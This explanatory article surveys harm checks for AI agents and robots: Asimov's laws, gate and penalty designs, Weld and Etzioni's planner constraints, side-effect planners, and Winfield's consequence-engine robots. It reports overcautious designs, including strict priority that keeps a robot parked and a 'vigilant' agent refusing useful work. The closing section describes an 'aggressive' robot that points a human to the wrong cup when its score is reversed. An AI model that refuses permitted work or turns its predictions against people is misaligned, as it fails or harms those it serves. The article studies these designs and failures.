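# Required harm checks in AI systems and whether they can constrain goal pursuit

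## What a harm check is and how it attaches to an objective

A harm check is a component inside or beside an AI system that estimates the harm of a proposed action before the system carries it out. The idea comes from fiction. In "Runaround", a story of March 1942, Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to do nothing while they get hurt. Obeying orders ranks below that, and the robot's own survival ranks below both. In the stories, the manufacturer builds the laws into the robots' brains, so an owner cannot simply order a robot to set them aside. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as a long thought experiment in engineering, to find out whether such laws could give people reliable control over a real machine.

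An AI system has an objective, which is whatever its makers built it to achieve or its user instructs it to achieve. It ranks possible actions by how well they serve this objective. A harm check is a part of the system that looks for harm, and it is also called a guardrail, governor, or consequence engine. The system itself runs the check on each action, whereas people write an impact assessment about a whole project. The question is whether a harm check can hold the system back when the harmful action is also the one that best serves the objective.

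### The parts of a harm check

A harm check needs a world model, a harm specification and a rule. The world model predicts what will follow from an action. The harm specification is the statement, rule set or learned model that tells the check which consequences count as harm. The rule fixes what happens once the estimate exists: the action runs, or it does not, or it drops in the ranking. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a formula in which the world model and the specification appear as separate factors. Slightly simplified, it reads

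P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′)

where s is the present situation, a is the proposed action, and the sum runs over every situation s′ that might come next. Suppose a hospital robot is about to push a trolley through a swing door. If the world model gives a 2% chance that the trolley will strike somebody behind the door, and the specification a 50% chance that such a blow hurts, the estimate is 1%. A rule with a threshold of 0.5% (the threshold is the highest estimated harm at which an action may still run) would stop the trolley. A robot whose model puts the chance of a collision at 0.2% arrives at 0.1% and pushes on, however good its specification and its rule may be.

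*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that most kinds of harm cannot be checked by judging an action by itself, without a world model. Without one, a developer can only verify which outputs go with which inputs, and harm usually lies in what an output causes. The paper's example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world outside the conversation, so a robust version of the rule needs a very detailed model of that world.

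Errors in the model also add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that an n-step plan is safe according to the model guarantees only that the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a line of research under safety by design, but says they remain hard to construct.

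Dalrymple and colleagues arrange harm specifications on a scale. It starts with no specification at all, then moves through the intuitions of human judges, a text in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets, and hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties. The scale ends with a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context, which nobody has. Designers of aircraft controllers and collision-avoiding robots routinely write formal rules, but writing them gets harder as the task becomes more open-ended.

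### Gate, harm cost and strict priority

The rule connects the harm check to the objective in one of three ways. A *gate* blocks any action whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold, and the objective ranks the remaining actions. A *harm cost* is part of the objective, and the system subtracts it from the action's value. Under *strict priority*, the system always prefers less harm to more success at the task, regardless of the size of either difference.

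A delivery robot with a choice of three routes shows how far these can come apart. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Value to the task | Estimated chance of injury | Value minus 10 per percentage point of risk | Value minus 50 per percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 100 | 5% | 50 | −150 |
| Side street | 70 | 0.9% | 61 | 25 |
| Footpath | 40 | 0.1% | 39 | 35 |

A gate with a threshold of 1% rules out the main road, so the robot takes the side street, which is worth more than the footpath. Under strict priority, it takes the footpath. With a harm penalty, it takes the side street at a weight of 10 and the footpath at a weight of 50. If the parcel becomes urgent and the main road is now worth 300, the robot's choices under the gate and strict priority stay the same. With the harm penalty, however, it takes the main road even at a weight of 50, because that route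 now has the highest score, 50.

A harm penalty restrains an objective only until the gain is large enough to outweigh it. That may be acceptable where the objective and the harm concern the same person, as in medicine. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) replace the value U of an outcome with U − λh, where h is the harm and λ its weight, and test this on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole. Setting λ to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the optimum, the drug's effect hardly changes with the dose while the harm rises steeply. The model therefore includes a dose with 90% less expected harm and only 2% less effect, which would not be chosen if the objective ignored harm.

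Strict priority can also make a system too cautious to be useful. A robot parked in its depot injures almost nobody, so under strict priority the delivery robot may never leave. Asimov's laws are written as a strict ranking, but in his stories they behave like weights. Clarke observes that in many of the stories every action carries some risk to a human, so a useful robot must judge how much risk is tolerable. In the first story, the robot Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. In "Runaround", a robot circles a dangerous spot at the distance where a weakly worded order and a strengthened drive for self-preservation cancel out.

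This problem is smaller when harm is judged yes or no, because many actions then count as harmless and the objective can choose among them. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a software planner that puts avoiding certain forbidden changes above the user's goal. If every way to reach the goal involves such a change, the planner refuses the request, so the priority works as a gate. They considered measuring harm numerically but decided against it because of the computation involved. An agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs can stop at any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no constraint.

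A gate also has a stopping point, because the system gains nothing by lowering the estimated harm further once it is below the threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a system must be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, because the pressure to optimise should end somewhere. An open-ended score does not allow this. However, a system that searches through many plans may find one that passes the gate only because the harm estimate is wrong.

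An *advisory check* cannot block an action; the acting system receives its output and may disregard it. A similar early example is the confirmation message shown before a user deletes all her files, which Weld and Etzioni count as a primitive way of keeping people from harming themselves. Here the user is the one who acts, and she can dismiss the warning with one keystroke. An advisory check and a gate can share the same world model, specification and code. The difference that matters for the objective is whether the action can run without passing the check.

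### What counts as harm

The simplest specification treats harm as a forbidden change of state. A designer writes down a condition, and an action is harmful if it makes the condition false where it was true at the start. In Weld and Etzioni's example, a person's files must all stay protected from readers. The agent may not make any more files readable, but it does not have to protect files that were readable before it began. Measuring from the starting state makes the agent responsible only for damage it adds. It also keeps any set of such prohibitions consistent, since an agent can always satisfy them all by changing nothing. However, someone has to think of every condition beforehand.

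Harm can also be defined as a bad event that has some probability of happening. Bengio and colleagues represent it as a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and their check rejects an action when the risk is too high. They do not specify the event. The developer need not write a specification either, provided that some process supplies data about harm, but they leave building that process to future work. A yes-or-no event works well for a check that either allows or rejects an action. However, a single event does not capture severity, so a designer who wants to treat a bruise and a death differently needs two events with two thresholds.

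Nor does the probability of a bad event reveal whether the action brought the event about. On the account that Richens and colleagues adopt from moral philosophy, an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. To make this exact they compare the outcome with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Leaving out the background circumstances, the harm of action a with outcome y is

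h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome it might have led to in this same case, and U is the value of an outcome to the person concerned. Taking the maximum with zero means that a case counts as harm only if the default would have been better. A harm check needs the expected harm before acting, which is the average of h over the possible outcomes.

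Their example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Treatment 1 kills nobody, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the 20% killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 1 saves 30% of all patients from dying of the disease and treatment 2 saves 40%, so after subtracting the harm, both raise survival by 30 points over no treatment. A gate on the probability of death cannot separate the two, because at any threshold it passes both or blocks both. A harm cost with λ = 1 does separate them, scoring treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 2 at 0.7.

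To be this precise, the check needs a causal model of how the treatment works. Survival statistics alone do not determine the harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues assume for most of their results that such a model is available.

The choice of default has drawn the sharpest criticism. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine correctly to a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the illness. If the default action is to follow the clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the formula yields no harm, although the patient was plainly harmed. They also borrow a case from the philosopher Bradley in which a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him that would have killed him anyway. Compared with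 what would have happened otherwise he is no worse off, yet the heart attack surely harmed him. (Richens and his co-authors have a more elaborate definition for such cases, which traces separate causal paths; the critics complain that it comes without a method for choosing the paths.)

Beckers and colleagues replace it with a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative would have caused a better one. By this definition, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a country without the custom. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures the amount of harm as the shortfall from the default level or from the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition is intractable except in small causal models and could not handle their drug example,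 where the dose varies continuously. This is a serious objection for a check that has to run before every action.

Either way, somebody has to choose the default, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge this. In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead with eight seconds to impact. Its design allows the driver ten seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence. The driver is injured, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. The manufacturer compares hitting the fence with hitting the vehicle, while the driver compares it with being warned, after which he says he would have swerved around the vehicle. Their definition shows that the two disagree about which options to consider, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. They also quote Bradley's view that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers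 should replace with better-behaved notions. Engineers can't realistically wait for philosophers to do that, but a harm specification does contain decisions by whoever wrote it.

### Misses and false alarms

Even with an agreed specification, the estimates will sometimes be wrong. A *miss* is a harmful action that the check lets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless action that it blocks. How much each matters depends on how rare harmful actions are. If a system proposes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, a gate that misses 10% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop 90 harmful actions and let 10 through. It will also block 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions.

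Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 actions the gate blocks are harmful. If a person spends a minute reviewing each, the reviews take 168 hours, nearly all of it spent releasing harmless actions. Lowering the threshold catches some of the 10 misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires better estimates. For half of the blocked actions to be harmful, with the same share of misses, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

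False alarms can also lead people to weaken the check. In one story Clarke discusses, robots keep "rescuing" workers from gamma radiation too brief to do them much harm, so officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause against allowing harm through inaction. Such a robot is allowed to drop a heavy weight towards a person because it knows it can catch the weight in time, but once the weight is falling, nothing requires the robot to catch it.

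## A 1994 planner that refuses harmful steps

Weld and Etzioni start with two examples of machines that do damage while carrying out an order. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steam roller, some lumps of tar and a patch of oil on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source texts of scientific papers) that nobody had backed up to tape.

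At the University of Washington, Etzioni and Weld were building the Internet Softbot, a program that carried out requests through a UNIX command line, file transfer and e-mail. It relied on a planner, which takes a description of the world and a goal and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) point out that a planner guaranteed to reach the goal can still be dangerous, because many plans may reach it with different side effects. They also admit that their safety ideas were preliminary and not yet implemented, so the evidence for this harm check consists of definitions and an analysis of the computation it requires, with no test results.

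Weld and Etzioni first considered other designs. An agent could prove in a general logic of time that each action is harmless before taking it, but the proofs would need too much computation. A designer could engineer the agent's reactions by hand so that they never do damage, but she would have to repeat the work for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni instead restricted what a harm specification can express, so that checking it takes little computation.

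### Dont-disturb and restore

A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that no action in the plan may make false. In the disk example, the condition is that every file is either on tape or still on the disk:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The sign ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. A *restore* constraint is weaker. The agent may violate the condition temporarily but should make it true again by the end. For example, it may decompress old mail files to search them and then compress them again.

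The agent ranks dont-disturb above the user's goal, and the goal above restore. It therefore refuses a request to free disk space if the only way to do so is to delete papers that have no copy, but it carries out an order even if that leaves one file uncompressed.

Choosing between dont-disturb and restore can be awkward, as the pothole robot example shows. If keeping the highway clear were a dont-disturb constraint, the robot could never do the repair, because it couldn't bring the steam roller onto the road. Under restore, the robot can bring the roller in and should remove it afterwards. But the goal takes priority over restore, so a robot that found no way to remove the roller would fill the hole and leave the roller in the traffic.

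To state dont-disturb exactly, let W₀ be the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the j-th of n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The sign ⊨ means that the condition follows from the description, and θ replaces the variables with particular things, such as f with paper.tex. Every instance of the condition that held at the start must still hold after each action. If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, it must meet this requirement in every order it allows.

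The "if" limits the constraint to new violations, so the agent may delete temporary files it made itself, which were neither on disk nor on tape when it began.

The "if" also guarantees that dont-disturb constraints never contradict one another. A user can even protect both a condition P and its opposite. Whichever held at the start has to stay true, so the agent may not change P. For constraints that require a condition to be true over some period, by contrast, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of them is consistent.

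Restore compares the start only with the final state Wₙ, and it makes an exception where the goal G itself requires the condition to be false (¬ means "not"):

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

### The test before each step

The planner builds its plan by adding actions that achieve whatever is still missing. Before adding an action, it works out when each of the action's effects would make each dont-disturb constraint's condition false. The answer can be "never", "always" or only under a further condition R. For example, if the constraint protects "P or Q" and the action makes P false, then R is "not Q", because making P false violates the constraint only if Q is also false.

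Suppose that paper.tex is on the disk, that no tape copy exists, and that the planner is considering the command rm paper.tex, which deletes the file. The test returns R = ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). In other words, the deletion breaks the constraint unless the file is on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow.* If the effect was already true at the start, the action adds no damage and the planner may use it. This fails here, because paper.tex exists at the start.
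2. *Confront.* Some effects occur only in certain circumstances, and the planner can make sure that those circumstances are absent. For instance, a copy command may overwrite a file only if the new name is already taken, so the planner would first free the name. The rm command deletes the file in all circumstances, so there is nothing to confront.
3. *Evade.* The planner arranges for R to be false once the action has run. Here it adds a step that archives paper.tex to tape, and then it can delete the file.
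4. *Refuse.* The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free the space.

That leaves evading and refusing. The planner can evade because the test runs while it is still building the plan, so it can add R as another goal. A gate that inspected only finished plans would have to reject the deletion, and the planner would have to find the tape drive option without help from the test.

The time for each test grows at most in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of elementary statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint once it has been rewritten as a list of "or" clauses that must all hold. An action with six effects, tested against the two-part tape constraint, needs on the order of twelve comparisons. The responses are also fast. Refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial description.

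The test is this fast because someone has already written down every effect of every action. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm.

How refusals affect the whole search is harder to predict. They leave fewer plans to examine, which sometimes speeds the planner up, but they can also force it to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never halt. The test can also raise false alarms, because it may return an R that is too broad when an effect contains a variable that the planner has not filled in. The resulting plan is still safe, but the planner may overlook another acceptable one. Weld and Etzioni believe that removing this flaw would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

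The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal. In a second phase, it adds steps to undo the mess, giving up on any cleanup it cannot achieve. This can go wrong if the first phase chooses an action that makes an irreversible mess when a clean alternative exists. Weld and Etzioni found no such case in the examples they investigated. They say this is because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

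### What the guarantee assumes

The dont-disturb check catches every violation within its own model, but the model has to meet the standard assumptions of classical planning. The agent must have complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, be the only cause of change, and be able to predict the effects of every action exactly. Weld and Etzioni add that each action's description must list every change the action makes. The plan that archives paper.tex and then deletes it can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

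The formula depends on complete knowledge because it protects a file only if the file's existence follows from the description W₀. If that description were incomplete, the formula would not protect a file the agent had never come across. The Softbot had only an incomplete description, because it could not know everything on the internet. When asked to send memos to "Mitchell at CMU", for example, it could not conclude that the one Mitchell it knew of there was the only one.

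Assuming that actions will have their predictable effects is no safer. If the tape is full and the archive command fails, the model still records a copy, so the deletion passes the test. If a colleague edits paper.tex after the archiving but before the deletion, the tape holds an old version. The condition "written to tape" is still true in the model, so the deletion goes ahead and the new text is lost.

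The harm specification also has gaps. The check misses the oil slick on the highway unless the description of the steam roller mentions leaks and somebody has listed a clean road as a condition to protect. A list can also protect too much. For example, the tape constraint covers even a file that the user could download again in a minute, so the planner would archive the file before deleting it or refuse to delete it.

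In all of these misses, the check ranked harm above the goal, as designed, but applied that ranking to a false description. So the strict priority does constrain pursuit of the goal, but only for harms that the model represents correctly.

*Planning for Contingencies*, a paper on plans with alternative branches, explains that assuming perfect knowledge allowed designers to prove their planning algorithms correct and complete. Weld and Etzioni present their two constraints as an illustration and do not claim that they are the right way to formalise the First Law. They say the most important open question is how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

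### Harm by others, and other open questions

Asimov's law also forbids a robot to stand by while a human comes to harm. Weld and Etzioni call an agent that prevents people from harming themselves *vigilant*, and they sketch how to extend their constraints to such agents. Each constraint would get an extra argument naming whose actions it governs, which could be "self" for the agent alone, a single user such as "Sam", or "everyone".

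They then raise objections to their own proposal. The agent does not know what other users are trying to do, so it might undo a change that somebody wanted, or tidy up while someone is still working. They also expect people would find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. And an agent without complete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for danger to prevent. This last objection is the most serious for a harm check, because an agent with a duty to prevent harm always has more to do.

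The two constraints also don't limit how much an agent consumes when its goal legitimately uses up resources. Weld and Etzioni suggest marking valuable resources with an instruction to consume as little as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least could require the same exhaustive search that had discouraged them from measuring harm numerically. They also ask whether an agent could handle trade-offs without the computationally demanding methods of decision theory, and how the safety of agents relates to the older field of software safety.

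### Planners that relaxed the assumptions

The same group first dropped the assumption that the planner has complete knowledge. In *The XII Planner*, Weld, Golden and Etzioni describe a planner that gathers information while it acts and does not treat everything it has not recorded as false. It still assumes that its records are correct, so it would rely on a wrong entry about the tape. The goal language of a related planner, PUCCINI, adopted the idea of restore. *Leap Before You Look* explains that a user can let the agent change a fact freely as long as the fact has its initial value again when the plan ends. A "hands-off" annotation forbids the agent to change a fact at all.

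Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, answered the call to arms and dropped the assumption that an action's effects are predictable. They use Markov decision processes, which assign a probability to each possible outcome of an action. Their algorithm finds the best course of action that obeys four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour. They prove the algorithm correct and report results from a real deployment. The proof shows that the agent obeys the constraints, but not that the designers chose the right constraints or probabilities.

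A plan can also change after passing its check, because the agent learns. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, verifies each plan before use and again after every change. Searching every state the plan can reach may take too long while the agent is working. She proves that certain kinds of learning can never break certain classes of constraint, so the agent can skip the recheck in those cases. For other kinds, she rechecks only what the change affected, and one of her algorithms ran up to half a billion times faster than a full check. Like Weld and Etzioni, she needs a person to turn the First Law into something testable, such as "Never delete a user's file."

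In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the need for such a list. Their simplest planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal while changing as few other facts as possible. Another looks for a plan that leaves other agents in the environment able to reach as many goals as possible. Most other research on side effects puts a penalty into the objective.

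In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot cross the oil, and the truck can clean at most three squares. An ordinary planner changed 17 facts besides the goal and cut a beaver and a raccoon off from all three places they might want to reach. A planner that minimised change altered only 13, but the animals still could not reach any of the three places. A planner that protected the animals' goals left only one place out of reach. At least in this example, counting changes is a poor substitute for knowing what the animals need. In some of the other test problems, minimising change did spare goals that ordinary planning had blocked.

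Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. Protecting the animals' goals raised the planning time from 0.5 to 38 seconds. In a storage problem, Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects by adding duplicates irrelevant to the task. Ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but preparing and solving the version that minimises change went from about 8 seconds to 213.

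These planners also rank harm differently from Weld and Etzioni's. A plan must reach the goal, and minimising damage comes second, so avoiding side effects ranks only as high as restore. If every route to the factory blocked every animal, the truck would still go. Part of the list also remains, because someone has to specify which of the other agents' goals count. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting those goals could disrupt other goals that nobody had considered. The planners also keep the classical assumptions that effects are certain and that the other agents act only after the robot has finished.

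*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses how much computation the search takes. Its planner must keep a forbidden condition false throughout the plan. During the search, it learns which states lead to that condition whatever the agent does next, so it can abandon a failing plan early. In a large experiment, this often worked better than only discarding states in which the condition already held.

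None of this work supplies the complete and correct model that the 1994 guarantee needs. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) calls incomplete models inevitable because nobody can describe an open environment precisely enough. Designers also simplify models deliberately to make planning faster. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) studies agents whose models leave out some possible outcomes. When one of these outcomes occurs, the agent has to stop and make a new plan, possibly in a place where stopping is dangerous. The paper recommends making the model more accurate for the states that lead up to the dangerous ones, because extra detail about the dangerous states helps only once the agent is already in them.

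## A robot that simulates the consequences of its actions

The 1994 planner could test an action only because someone had already listed all its effects. In Bristol, a group led by the roboticist Alan Winfield built robots that instead calculate the effects by simulating each available action before taking one. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call the simulating component a *consequence engine*.

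Robot developers routinely use simulators to try out control software before they load it onto a real machine. The consequence engine is a simulator of this kind that runs while the robot is moving. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, lists its contents as a world model with physics, a model of the robot and of others nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's own control program. (Some later language-model agents make such predictions in words.) The engine repeats the following loop:

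1. It sets the simulation to the present positions of the robot, the people and the hazards.
2. It simulates one available action and records what happens to the robot and to each person.
3. An evaluator gives each outcome a danger score.
4. When every available action has its scores, a rule sorts the actions and passes the result to the part of the controller that selects the next move.

The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can drive around normally without it.

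### The hole in the ground

Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with an example in which a robot and a human are both approaching a hole. The robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
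| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs the actions that are least dangerous to the human. Here the human's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the rule outputs "ahead right", the action that scores 4. The robot runs into the human, although two other actions would have kept the robot perfectly safe.

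Adding the two scores would give the same answer here, since the totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10. But suppose a collision scored 6 for each party. Its total of 12 would be higher than the 10 for standing still, so the robot would not choose it, and the human would fall in. The actual rule gives the human's safety strict priority over the robot's. It compares only the human's scores, so it would still select the collision, where the human scores 6 instead of 10.

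The rule does not include the robot's destination. The controller uses the destination only to choose among the actions that the rule outputs. While nobody is in danger, the rule outputs all the safe actions, and the robot takes whichever brings it closest to its destination. Once a human is heading for the hole, the rule may output only one action, and the destination then has no effect on the choice. When the danger has passed, the human's scores are equal again and the robot continues on its way.

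The robot evaluates standing still like any other action. Weld and Etzioni's agent could always satisfy its prohibitions by changing nothing, but here inaction scores 10 for the human, so the robot chooses another action. Winfield and colleagues note the resemblance to Asimov's First Law, which also covers harm through inaction, and add that an ethicist might not accept the robot as ethical in any formal sense. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie" because it follows harm-minimising rules that it can neither choose nor justify.

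### Experiments with one, two and three robots

The group tested the engine on e-pucks, small, simple wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine, and the others stood in for humans. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, and a 60-centimetre square counted as the hole. The stand-ins could avoid obstacles using infra-red but could not detect the hole, so they drove straight towards it.

An e-puck has too little computing power for the simulator, so a laptop ran it and communicated with the robot over WiFi. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and the engine started a new loop every half second, so each loop could simulate 300 seconds. That was enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 actions. Each action was a drive to one point on a grid around the hole and the goal.

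A motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the experimenters entered the hole into the world model in advance. The robot could not have responded to a hazard that they had left out. The experiments therefore tested prediction and choice, but not perception.

The e-pucks also used a different rule from the one in the example. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that each action was scored by a weighted sum of how close it brought the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot or a stand-in in danger, and how close it brought the robot to the stand-ins. The robot took the action with the highest score. This rule weighs harm against progress toward the goal, but the group chose the weights so that it behaved like the strict ranking. This is possible in a small arena because no single move can bring the robot more than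 about a metre closer to its goal.

In the first trial, the robot was alone, and the straight line to its goal led into the hole. It went round the hole every time. In the second trial, a stand-in for a human headed for the hole. The robot left its course and drove at the stand-in, whose obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. The robot then went on to its goal. This also worked every time, though the paper does not give the number of runs for either trial. The rescue depended on the stand-in swerving as programmed, so the engine scored a near miss as a collision.

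The third trial added a second stand-in, and both started at the same distance from the hole. According to Winfield's blog, the robot saved one stand-in in 16 of the 33 runs and both in 3. It saved neither in the other 14, even though it had enough time to save at least one.

The robot failed because it kept changing direction. The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of its previous choice. When both stand-ins were in almost equal danger, a slight change in their positions could change which rescue the engine ranked first, so the robot turned towards one, then the other, until it was too late to save either. Many of the successes were due to chance. The stand-ins never started at exactly the same place and moment, so sometimes the engine detected danger to one of them first. After the robot saved that one, the run resembled the second trial, and occasionally it had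 time to reach the other.

More accurate predictions would probably not have prevented the dithering, because the engine had correctly detected danger to both stand-ins. Having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it is not a simple remedy either. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, a set of workshop slides (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015), calls that "just as bad". Starting afresh also had a benefit in the second trial. The engine assumes that a stand-in will keep its current heading and speed, which is never quite true, and fresh positions correct the error as the robot gets closer. The group could have added a rule for choosing between two people in equal danger, but left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

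### The humanoid version

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) transferred the design to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One NAO carried the engine, now part of an "Ethical Layer", and another played the human. The arena contained two tables, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. The first robot inferred from the second's gaze which table the second was walking to. It then compared up to five places it could go itself: the two tables and three points along the second robot's predicted path.

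For each action, the layer rates the human's predicted safety from 0 to 1. If the rating is 0.75 or less, it alone determines the action's score. With the published settings, a rating this low means the human would end up within about 36 centimetres of the dangerous table. Above 0.75, the score combines the robot's own safety with whether the action obeys an order. The layer overrides the robot's current course only if the best action scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which reduces needless switching when the scores are noisy.

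Four experiments, all with the same code, tested the priorities in Asimov's laws:

- With no order and nobody in danger, the robot turned away from the dangerous table that was its initial target.
- When the human ordered it to go to the dangerous table, it went.
- When the human walked towards the dangerous table, it blocked her way, although this brought it closer to the danger than she was.
- When she had ordered it to the safe table and then walked towards the dangerous one, it disobeyed until it had stopped her. Then it carried out the order.

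None of these experiments put two humans in danger at once, so they do not show whether the 0.2 margin would stop the dithering. The set-up also made rescue easy, because the robot could walk more than twice as fast as the human, who always stopped when the robot came within half a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of the human to be the hardest part of such a system, though they think it only needs to be as complex as the robot and its job require.

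### What the formal verification proved

Dennis and colleagues wanted more certainty than trials can give, so they rewrote the consequence engine as a software agent and examined it with a *model checker*, a tool that goes through every possible execution of a program to test whether a stated property always holds. A model checker needs a finite number of situations, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

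They proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that a human never falls into the hole if the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her. They could not prove that no human ever falls in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the human. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%.

That 72% shows how a goal can cause harm even when it ranks below human safety. The humans had to move at least once before the robot could tell that they were in danger. Its first move therefore served only its goal, and always took it to the same far corner, where the hole cut it off from the second human. The engine had applied its ranking correctly at every step. But it simulates a single action at a time and, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, cannot work out that an innocent move will leave it with only bad options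 later. (They add that the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among the equally good squares.)

They then tested the selection rule without the grid. The engine received four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. This makes 16 combinations for one action and 65,536 for all four, and the model checker covered every one. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted the same for all the others.

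This result guarantees that the rule makes the right choice given the simulator's predictions, so it would hold even if those predictions were always wrong. It applies to the rewritten engine, which uses a strict ranking, and not to the weighted sums used on the e-pucks. The ranking is simple, so it cannot let a robot move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction, and it rates an outcome as equally bad in every context.

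### The same predictions in a harmful robot

To protect people, a consequence engine has to predict what is bad for them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, argue that anyone who changes how the robot scores those predictions can use them to do harm. Their example is a shell game, in which a player bets on which of several cups hides a swindler's ball. The player's robot assistant has X-ray vision and can point out the correct cup.

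In the laboratory version, two NAO robots played the human and the assistant, and two marked positions on the floor served as the cups. The experimenters gave only the assistant the correct position, and the human started walking towards one of the two. About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either position, or pointing to either position. It assumed the human would go wherever it pointed.

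An earlier version of the paper, by Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), describes how the assistant scored each action. The predicted outcome has value q_h for the human and q_e for the assistant. The three robots in the experiment differed in one line of code.

| Robot | Score | Human heads for the correct position | Human heads for the wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct position |
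| Competitive | q_e | Goes there itself and blocks her | Goes to the correct position itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong position | Does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". The assistant's only goal in this experiment was to maximise the score, so reversing the score's sign naturally reversed its behaviour. Still, harm checks do add a risk. Switching a check off makes the robot indifferent to harm, but reversing the check's score makes it seek harm out, and a better model of people's weaknesses and preferences makes it more effective at causing that harm.

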